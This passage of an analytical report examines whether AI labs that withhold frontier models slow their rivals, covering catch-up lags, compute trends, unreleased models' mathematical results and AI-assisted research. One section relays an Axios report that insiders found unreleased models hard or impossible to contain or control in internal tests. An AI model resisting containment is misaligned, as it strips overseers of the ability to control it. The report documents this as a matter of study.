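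However, a lab can compete with GPT-3 without copying it exactly. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it until December 2021. Anyone going by publication dates would have thought DeepMind took 19 months to catch up. The first comparable model that outsiders knew of came from the South Korean company Naver in May 2021.

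Cottier found that computing power was the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3. He estimates that a typical project spent 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a 90% range from 3 to 81 times. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, he estimates that compute cost OpenAI $49 million for GPT-3 and Meta $6 million for OPT-175B. Much of the difference came from better chips, but $6 million was still far more than most university groups could afford.

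The next obstacle was expertise. Engineers had to know how to train one model across many processors and how to find the fault when training went wrong. Money could partly make up for inexperience. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by 2022 with $2 million of compute, but that about four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have managed it with $10 million, because they could afford more mistakes.

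Unpublished details mattered less, and their estimated effects were small compared with the 23 months. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, tried to replicate GPT-3 and ended up with a much smaller model. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed the group by two months and the lack of a ready dataset delayed it by four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more engineers, by about two weeks. OpenAI had published the settings it used to train GPT-3, and copying them saved EleutherAI about a month.

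Leading labs such as DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. But Cottier thinks they did not know how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably language models improved with size, until they read OpenAI's papers. He does not think anything else OpenAI published about GPT-3 made much difference to them. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, recalled that DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before GPT-3, but that the GPT-3 paper gave the effort a push within the organisation.

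Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had not published, it would have taken another six months (90% range: 1 to 18 months) for anyone else to reach GPT-3's capabilities or discover the scaling laws behind it. The formula for a rival's delay needs estimates like this, but the wide range shows how little even a careful study can establish. He also thinks the delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher likely slowed the spread of such models significantly, though he doesn't estimate precisely by how much. Cottier wanted AI capabilities to spread more slowly, and he warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition.

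OpenAI kept developing its models while it restricted access to them. The restricted service probably helped, because customers paid for it and their prompts became training data for later versions that followed instructions better. The restriction also gave some outsiders a reason to build their own models. Meta presented OPT-175B as a remedy for researchers' lack of access. The international project behind BLOOM presented its open model the same way, and French public agencies supported it with about €3 million of computing time. Neither project overtook the leading labs, but they gave hundreds or thousands of people a model of roughly GPT-3's size two years after OpenAI had built GPT-3.

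### Meena and LaMDA

Google announced Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, in January 2020. It published a paper and sample conversations but did not release a public demonstration, saying it first had to weigh the risks. Three months later Facebook released the weights of a larger chatbot, BlenderBot. Its researchers could not use Meena, so they asked people to compare BlenderBot's conversations with the ones Google had published, and most preferred BlenderBot.

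Google continued the work and in May 2021 announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, which it also kept from the public. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said in 2022 that ethical concerns were the most important reason for keeping such models private, and that her managers were really worried about misuse. A wrong or offensive answer could also have hurt Google's business, which depended on people trusting its search engine. Outsiders cannot tell how much each concern influenced Google's decision.

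Turc added that Google was wary of using text-generating models even in its internal products. This case therefore differs from one in which a lab withholds a model from customers while its own staff get the full benefit. Google still continued its research, and by April 2022 it had announced PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter language model that it also did not release.

Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, two engineers who had led the work on Meena and LaMDA, left Google in 2021 after it declined to release their chatbot. They founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbot to the public in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. Google opened its LaMDA-based chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. That was 22 months after it announced LaMDA, and the public could already use two competing products.

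This is the closest of the four cases to replacement. OpenAI had its own language models and did not need access to LaMDA to build ChatGPT. Google's caution therefore did little to slow its main rival, and Google probably lost some of its lead in conversational models as a result. The caution also allowed knowledge to spread, since engineers who want people to use their work can leave and rebuild it elsewhere, which controls on access cannot prevent.

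Still, if Google had opened LaMDA to everyone in mid-2021 and it had become as popular as ChatGPT later did, the commercial race might have begun more than a year sooner. We can't know whether it would have been that popular. ChatGPT owed some of its success to training on human ratings of its answers, and the 2021 version of LaMDA might have disappointed people.

### GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, on 14 March 2023. The model was available inside OpenAI for six months before the release, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026). Some members of the public also used GPT-4 before then without knowing it, because Microsoft had put a version into Bing in February.

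Holding back GPT-4 did not prevent competitive pressure, because an older model in a convenient form was enough to start a race. During the hold, OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a model well behind GPT-4, and it alarmed Google's managers. Anthropic, which had kept its own chatbot, Claude, private in 2022, released it on the same day as GPT-4. Even if OpenAI had released GPT-4 on the day training ended, Google's alarm could have come at most about three months sooner.

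Rivals took much longer to match GPT-4 itself. Google and Anthropic first publicly released models that were roughly as good in February and March 2024, about a year after GPT-4's release and 18 months after its training ended. Neither company is known to have had an equivalent much earlier, but outsiders might not have heard of one, as with Gopher. If rivals needed to see GPT-4 before they could make progress, the hold delayed them by at most the seven months it lasted. They could probably make some progress without seeing it, since GPT-3 had already shown them the value of scale.

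OpenAI also disclosed much less this time. Its GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power, citing competition and safety. In 2022 Cottier had put a 70% chance on the leading labs becoming more secretive about their language models, and the GPT-4 report fits that forecast. The secrecy continued after the release, so any delay it caused rivals is separate from the effect of the seven-month hold.

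### What four cases can show

The table compares the cases on how long outsiders waited and how hard the models were to copy.

| Model | Wait for general access | First comparable model elsewhere | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (largest version) | 9 months from announcement | Within 6 months of announcement | About $50,000 for the Brown students' copy |
| GPT-3 | 18 months from the paper, through the interface; weights never released | 7 months from the paper inside DeepMind; 12 months in public | About $6 million of compute for Meta's approximate copy |
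| LaMDA | 22 months from announcement | At most 18 months from announcement, with ChatGPT | No estimate |
| GPT-4 | 7 months from end of training | About 18 months from end of training, in public | No estimate for a copy; OpenAI's chief executive put the original above $100 million |

The cost of copying the newest model rose roughly a hundredfold between the Brown students' work in 2019 and Meta's in 2022. GPT-2 is a poor guide to later models, because no pair of students could have copied GPT-4 with donated computing time. But the cost of copying any particular model falls as chips and software improve. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes how anyone renting a suitable machine could by then train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch at that price. As frontier models grew, withholding their weights kept them out of reach of universities and small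 companies for longer, but it did much less to hold back the few companies that could afford to train their own.

These four cases are a small sample, and three come from the same company. The labs' motives were mixed, and the models differed in how far ahead of the field they were. In all four cases, the lab announced the model or released a related product before most outsiders could use the model itself, so the cases provide little evidence about what would happen if a lab kept a model completely secret. Any strong model that a lab trained in these years and never mentioned would be missing from this comparison.

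The labs' own research continued in every case, and there is no sign that holding models back slowed it, though nobody has measured how fast it would have gone otherwise. The best evidence for a delay among the leading labs concerns the GPT-3 and Gopher papers, which revealed knowledge those labs could use. This evidence is one researcher's estimate, and it concerns the publication of results more than access to the models.

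## How quickly do rivals match a new frontier model?

The catch-up lag (L in the formula for a rival's delay) is the time between when one developer releases a model at a given capability level and when another developer reaches that level. It is the part of the formula that outsiders can often observe. It is easier to measure for recent models than it was for GPT-3, because Epoch AI now puts most major models on one scale, the ECI. The lag depends a good deal on the rival. Developers of open-weight models (models that anyone can download), most of them Chinese, have recently followed the leaders by roughly four to ten months, depending on the test. The leading American labs have typically matched each other within about three months.

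### Measuring a lag

Epoch AI starts from the follower's best model on a given day and looks back for the last date on which the world's best model was no better:

lag on a day = that day − last date when the frontier was no better than the follower's best model

It repeats this for every day in a period and takes the average.

A single measurement of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier can be badly out of date within weeks, so averages are more useful. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.0 in Epoch AI's table of models. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. The lag then grew each day until an open-weight model passed Gemini 3 Pro. GLM-5.2, released in mid-June by another Chinese developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu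 AI), fell short at 152.0, and by then the lag was seven months. A month later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and cut the lag to a little over four months.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, by the blogger scaling01, contrasts this backward-looking lag with a forward-looking one, the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. A lab deciding whether to hold back a model cares about the forward-looking lag, but nobody can measure it until the follower has caught up. The backward-looking lag is a reasonable substitute only if the followers' pace relative to the leaders stays roughly the same.

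### Open-weight and Chinese developers

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average difference in score was 7 points. The gap had sometimes closed altogether. In the summer of 2024 Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

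Epoch AI repeated the exercise for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. This is weak evidence that the gap had widened, because four months is well inside the earlier confidence interval and the two calculations differ. The earlier one averaged the lag over capability levels, while the later one averaged it over days, which gives more weight to long-lasting gaps.

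Chinese developers look further behind. Between 2023 and the end of 2025 they trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, with a minimum of four months and a maximum of 14. The maximum comes from GPT-4, which no Chinese model matched until May 2024. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, but the Chinese average is twice the open-weight one, partly because Meta, an American company, had open models that were ahead of the Chinese ones for parts of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI also used a stricter rule for ties in the Chinese comparison, treating two models as equal if their scores were within one point, while for open-weight models it used a statistical test.

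The lag has probably shortened since. In December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old. According to later scores in Epoch AI's table, Chinese developers matched GPT-5 after eight months (GLM-5.1, April 2026), Gemini 3 Pro after six (Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, May) and GPT-5.3 Codex after a little over five (Kimi K3, July). These are only three cases, and a stronger American release could lengthen the lag again.

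### Why 8 points comes out as four months

For 2026, Epoch AI reports an 8-point gap and a four-month lag, which seem inconsistent. The frontier has risen by about 15 points a year, so an 8-point gap should take 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months to close. At Epoch AI's more recent estimate of 14 points a year, it would take nearly seven months.

Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI treats uncertainty. Every ECI score is an estimate from a limited set of benchmark results. To see how much the scores might vary, Epoch AI draws many random samples from these results, with repeats allowed, and recalculates every model's score from each sample. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. This is a generous test, because the open model can score lower in the other 95%.

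If this test counted Kimi K2.6 as tied with Gemini 3 Pro, the lag would be measured from 11 December, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 155.1, instead of from 18 November. The lag on Kimi's release day would then fall from five months to a little over four. The 8-point figure does not allow for ties because it is the difference between the best open and closed models' scores, averaged over days. When Epoch AI required an open model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months, close to what 8 points would suggest.

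After about four months, benchmark results no longer rule out that an open model is as good as the closed one. After about six months, the open model is more likely than not to be as good, so six months is the better figure for judging how long a lab stays ahead.

### Particular skills and private tests

A model can catch up overall but still lag in the skill that worries people. Cybersecurity matters most because labs often give it as their reason for holding a model back. On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on an index of only cyber tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on that index.

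Two government bodies had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, and got broadly similar results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was then four months old. On longer exercises that require a model to work through a simulated network, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months old. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, and judged its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

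Forecasts of these gaps are hard to check. In May 2026 Amodei said China was six to 12 months behind on the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, and Axios took this as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks did not specifically test dangerous cyber skills, and Epoch AI's October figure is at the bottom of Amodei's range. His forecast may have been slightly too long, or about right.

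The choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of skill. A model can score higher on a public benchmark than its ability warrants if its developer trained it on similar questions or failed to remove the benchmark's own questions from the training data. Private benchmarks reduce this problem because their questions are not published. An independent analysis in 2026 compared eight private benchmarks with nine public ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months.

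The analysts concluded from about 110 such gaps that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The gap on both was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. Epoch AI also warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so its own four-month estimate may be too low.

The true lag may be shorter than 8 to 10 months. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese models on another company's copy to avoid sending their questions to the developer, and the copy may not work as well as the original. OpenAI had some access to the FrontierMath questions, so closed models may have crossed those thresholds sooner than their ability justified. Few benchmarks had tested every important model, and the analysts, who used Claude Opus 4.7 for much of the work, had to judge which gaps were fair comparisons.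 But closed labs have more business customers and more feedback from real use, so the gap in everyday work could be larger than any benchmark shows. Allowing for both, a lag of six to nine months in actual ability seems more plausible than four, though the evidence is not enough to settle the figure.

### How long the leading labs stay ahead of each other

The evidence above doesn't show how quickly Google or Anthropic would match OpenAI, which is usually measured by how long each model stays on top. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports that GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year after March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

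The seven-week figure overstates how quickly rivals catch up, because a model can lose first place to a newer one from the same company. Epoch AI's later table shows 17 changes of leader, counting the one that ended GPT-4's run, and in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. GPT-5.3 Codex, for example, led for only four weeks before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, but that doesn't show how quickly Anthropic or Google caught up.

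A better measure is how long each record stood before a different lab matched it. The time until another lab set a new record gives only an upper limit, because a rival can match an old record without setting a new one. For example, GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 in December 2025, and the next record-setter from another lab was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, six months later. But Anthropic came within a tenth of a point of that score after eight weeks, with Claude Opus 4.6, and passed it after 18 weeks, with Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 did not set a new record because OpenAI had already raised the record by the time it came out.

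Epoch AI's table also lists models that set no record, so it can be used to find the first model from another lab to match a new frontier model. The table below shows how long it took another lab to score at least as high, and how long it took one to score within one point, the rule Epoch AI used for Chinese models.

| Record | Released | First score at least as high from another lab | Wait | First score within one point | Wait |
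|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 352 days | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 104 days | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 69 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 216 days | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 days |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 days | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 days |
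| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 days | GPT-5.2 | 23 days |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 126 days | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 56 days |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (OpenAI) | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 112 days | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 70 days |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 96 days | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 84 days |
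| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 47 days | Claude Fable 5 | 47 days |

There were 16 records between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5, including some smaller ones that the table leaves out. Another lab took a median of 90 days to match a record and 47 days to come within a point of it. GPT-4 was an exception, holding the record for a year. Fable 5 took the record on 9 June 2026 with a score of 162.5. No other lab had matched that by 2 August, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had come within 1.5 points.

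These waits are approximate. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, which is wider than the gap between most neighbouring records. Epoch AI also re-estimates old scores as new results come in. An earlier version of its table put Fable 5 at 161.0, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.3, so on those figures Anthropic had not matched OpenAI's April record. Even the full list gives only a rough upper limit on the true lag, because it uses release dates, and a rival may have had an equally good model for weeks while it finished its safety tests.

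Still, on these numbers, a leading lab that holds back a model for six months should expect a rival to match its score before the hold ends. If the lab behind each record had waited six months, and its rivals had kept to their actual release dates, another lab would have reached the same score within that time in 15 of the 17 cases from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The exceptions are GPT-4 and o3, and xAI came within a fifth of a point of o3 in under three months.

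### Catching up with less compute

The followers' lags are short in view of how little compute they have, in some cases less than a tenth of a leading lab's. They can keep up partly because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls over time, as developers find better training methods and collect better data. If it falls by a factor of E each year, a follower with R times less compute than the leader used can reach the leader's level after:

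years = log R / log E

Researchers disagree widely about E. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated from the text-prediction performance of language models released between 2012 and 2023 that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need 25 months to catch up. In late 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, suggested from a preliminary analysis of more recent models that the fall might be as fast as 60-fold a year. The same follower would then need less than seven months.

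Comparing pairs of models using Epoch AI's data and compute estimates shows how such different answers arise. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B roughly matched GPT-4 after 15 months with a seventh of the compute, a reduction of about fivefold a year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came close to GPT-5's score after eight and a half months, also with about a seventh of the compute, which is 15-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet after six months with about an eighth, which is nearly 60-fold a year.

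No single pair of models gives a reliable rate. Epoch AI labels its compute figures for GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as speculative because the labs have not published them. The leading labs also did not try to reach those scores with as little compute as possible, so some of the apparent saving was available from the start. Picking the quickest successful imitator gives a higher rate than fitting a trend to every model. Of the two published estimates, one measures text prediction, which mainly reflects pre-training, and the other measures benchmark scores, which also benefit from reinforcement learning and from training on the outputs of stronger models.

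Recent lags fit the higher estimates of E better. If the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be about two years behind, and they have not been that far behind on any of the measures above. But a high E would partly reflect direct or indirect copying from leaders, so followers' measured rate of improvement might drop if leaders stopped releasing their best models.

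### Lags measured while the leaders were releasing

Every figure in this section has the same problem, because Epoch AI and the others measured these lags during years when the leading labs put nearly every major model on sale within months of finishing it. Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap between open and closed models as a cycle that depends on these releases. A frontier lab deploys an advance at scale and jumps ahead, then other labs work out what it did, build it into their own models and close the gap. If that is right, withholding a model would lengthen the lag, since other labs would start work later or with less information.

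The observed lag alone is not enough to calculate how long a hold delays the follower, because the delay also depends on T, the time the follower would need unaided. Suppose a follower has been matching each release after four months, and the leader now holds back a model for six months. That four-month lag is compatible with a T of four, nine or 20 months, but by the earlier formula the hold would delay the follower by zero, five or six months respectively.

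Indirect evidence suggests different answers for different rivals. The leading labs often match a new model too quickly for copying to explain it. Other labs broke half of the 16 records after GPT-4 in less than about three months, the time Ho allows for a new training run. OpenAI matched Gemini 3 Pro in 23 days, so it must have trained most of GPT-5.2 before it saw Google's model. Rivals this close were working in parallel, so withholding one model would probably have changed their release dates very little, although they may well have drawn on earlier releases.

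Followers probably depend more on the leaders' releases. Their lag is long enough to fit a full training run after the release they are copying, and several have allegedly distilled the leaders' models heavily. The four to ten months measured for open-weight developers is therefore the minimum time they would need if the leaders withheld their models, and the actual time could be about the same or several times longer.

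Withholding models would also distort the measured gap. Most withheld models have no ECI score, so followers seem to catch up during a hold even when the leaders' real position is unchanged or improving. Epoch AI gives this as another reason why its estimate may be too low. The effect could be large. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was 5 points below the best released model. If OpenAI and Anthropic had trained the same models but released nothing after GPT-5.4 Pro in March, the published gap would have been little more than 1 point, and China would have seemed nearly level. This assumes that Moonshot would have built an equally good Kimi K3 without the spring's American releases to learn from, which the lags cannot show.

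## Does development continue inside a lab while a model is withheld?

Development continues while a model is withheld. OpenAI and Google kept working on language models while they held back releases between 2019 and 2023, and since mid-2025 unreleased models have produced mathematical results that outsiders can check. It is harder to say how far ahead these models are of those on sale, and how much they speed up work on the next model.

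### Results from unreleased models

Mathematical results are the clearest evidence outsiders have of what a lab's most advanced unreleased models can do, because a lab can publish a proof without giving anyone access to the model that wrote it.

On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Three former medallists graded the proofs for OpenAI, and the model's score of 35 out of 42 would have earned a gold medal. OpenAI said it would not release anything this good at mathematics for several months, and GPT-5, which it released on 7 August, was a different model. On 21 July, Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of Gemini that it first offered only to some mathematicians. In late November, DeepSeek published the weights of a specialised model that, by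 its own account, also reached gold level on these problems. OpenAI's unreleased model was therefore about four months ahead of a downloadable one on this test, a lag similar to those Epoch AI measured for released models.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had helped solve part of the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is one of seven that each carry a $1 million prize. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

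Anthropic's example concerns the Riemann hypothesis, another of the prize problems. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which would reveal a good deal about how prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of the zeros. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised that figure to 67.2%. The company said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

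Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). They confirmed that the library states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent checking programs accept the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which covered all 175,187 files and found that the proof assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the proof. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed the Waterloo check and Sutherland's.

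People are much further from understanding the proof. Rubinstein's draft explanation is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes the president of the institute that offers the prize as saying that reaching real understanding would be "long and difficult". But the machine checks establish that Alpöge and Claude produced a correct proof.

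Which model Alpöge used is less certain. He did not name it in his announcement, as International Business Times noted in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Four days later, Mills (2026) described it as an unreleased "research" version in Axios's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Anthropic had used the same words for the model behind its August result, but they may be different models.

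None of these results measures how far the best internal models are ahead of the best public ones. That would require giving a publicly available model the same problem, budget and expert help. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach and worked with it for about six weeks. OpenAI's September effort involved $15 million and 10,000 AI systems, according to a Guardian report relayed in Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*. Few customers could spend that much on one problem, even if they had the same model. Charnock and colleagues point out that using more computing power when a model is run can raise its effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute would suggest. Some of the apparent lead of internal models could therefore come from higher spending.

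### What insiders told Axios

According to the Axios report of 24 November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they had released. The sources said these models were difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

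Mills names none of these sources and gives no benchmark scores, so readers can't tell whether "far more powerful" means a few months of ordinary progress or much more. Worried employees are also probably more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, and the mathematical results make it plausible that the unreleased models are considerably stronger in at least one field.

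Neither company's reply, as Mills quotes it, disputes that claim. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost. It also said it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security. Only this last point clearly concerns a slowdown in development, and it was a delay to training, not a hold on release.

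The companies were also still releasing models. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use a week before the Axios report, after postponing GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons.

### How a withheld model can help its maker

A researcher testing a new training method has to write the code, start a small training run, watch for faults and analyse the results. A model with access to the lab's code and computers can do part of each step, and many copies can work on different experiments at once. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* notes that labs often give their staff "helpful-only" versions, which try to comply with any request, and that internal systems may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Staff may therefore get more out of the same model than customers would.

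A lab can also use a withheld model to train other models. The withheld model can write problems with worked solutions, which the lab can filter and use to train its next model. It can grade answers during reinforcement learning. The lab can also distil it into smaller models that cost less to run, and sell those.

In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis claimed that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Opus, which Anthropic had promised to release that year but never did. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic had finished the model, found that it performed well, and used it to generate data and grade answers for a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This made economic sense because few customers would want the larger model if the smaller one could be trained to do most of what the larger one could at a lower price. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for the previous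 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Lee (2024), in *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, doubted that this was the full explanation. Bloomberg had reported that the release was behind schedule and that the leading labs were disappointed with their recent large training runs. Lee thought that this report and the first explanation could both be true. He argued that if Opus had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have sold it at a high price, just as OpenAI had begun charging $200 a month for its best version of o1.

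Amodei contradicted SemiAnalysis in January 2025, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He dated the training to nine to 12 months earlier. That fits the first version of Sonnet, from June 2024, so he may not have meant the improved version that followed in October. The claim about Opus remains unconfirmed and is not good evidence that labs withhold models to teach smaller ones, though nothing prevents them from doing so.

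### Claude's share of Anthropic's work

Stix and colleagues note that in March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that it wrote about 90% of Anthropic's own code, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic gives a slightly lower figure, saying that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The two figures may count different things.

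AI does a smaller share of research, but that share is growing quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and people could reasonably disagree about what counts as leading it.

The most directly relevant figure is for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used widely before its release. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the model raised staff productivity fourfold on average. If that finding is right, staff had this help while outsiders were still waiting for the model.

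But a fourfold gain in productivity does not make a lab's models improve four times as fast, because researchers also have to wait for training runs and experiments to finish. Suppose people's work takes up a share s of the time needed to develop a model, AI makes that work k times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If people's work takes 40% of development time and becomes four times faster, development speeds up by a factor of 1.43. Even if that work took no time, the factor would be only 1.67. A fourfold gain would double the pace only if people's work took two-thirds of development time.

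The same arithmetic limits how much each new model can speed up work on the next. Suppose a new generation of models takes 12 months without AI help. If AI makes the work that fills 40% of that time four times as fast, the total falls to 8.4 months. If the resulting model makes that work eight times as fast, the generation after that takes 7.8 months, which saves less than three more weeks. This simple calculation could understate the speedup, because an AI that chose better experiments or found ways to train with less computing power would also shorten the waiting.

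Anthropic's own evidence roughly matches this arithmetic. In the system card, the technical document released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, the company reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. A month later, METR estimated a 1.9-fold speed-up, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which is compatible with Anthropic's report. Anthropic was probably moving considerably faster than in 2024, but far more slowly than an 80% share of the code might suggest.

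We also can't attribute this speed-up to withholding. Staff use a new model whether or not the company sells it, and versions of Claude that customers can also buy presumably do much of its work at Anthropic. Internal use explains why withholding a model need not slow a lab down, but withholding speeds the lab up only if it frees computers or staff for research.

### Whether labs will keep their best models to themselves

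The interview study by Field and colleagues gives some idea of what researchers expected before most of this happened. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether labs would offer the public a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave clear answers, ten expected labs to keep such a model for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on things like the company's culture or government action.

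The study's sample was small and not random, and ten participants came through personal contacts and recommendations. The researchers used Claude to sort the answers into categories. The abstract also gives a higher figure for a looser claim, that 17 of 25 expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for themselves. The researchers do not explain how the two figures relate.

Besides the need for revenue, participants saw other pressures on labs to release their models. Seven expected governments to intervene if a lab kept a powerful model to itself, and one of them thought the FBI would raid the lab. Four argued that labs know too little about other industries to make full use of such a model, so they would earn more by letting specialists find uses for it. Three doubted that a lab could keep its advantage for long, because employees change jobs and rivals make the same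 discoveries.

So far their expectations have only partly come true. Anthropic says its models do a large part of its research, but it still sells models that are good at such work. Labs seem to be keeping their newest models internal for a while rather than withholding every model that can do research.

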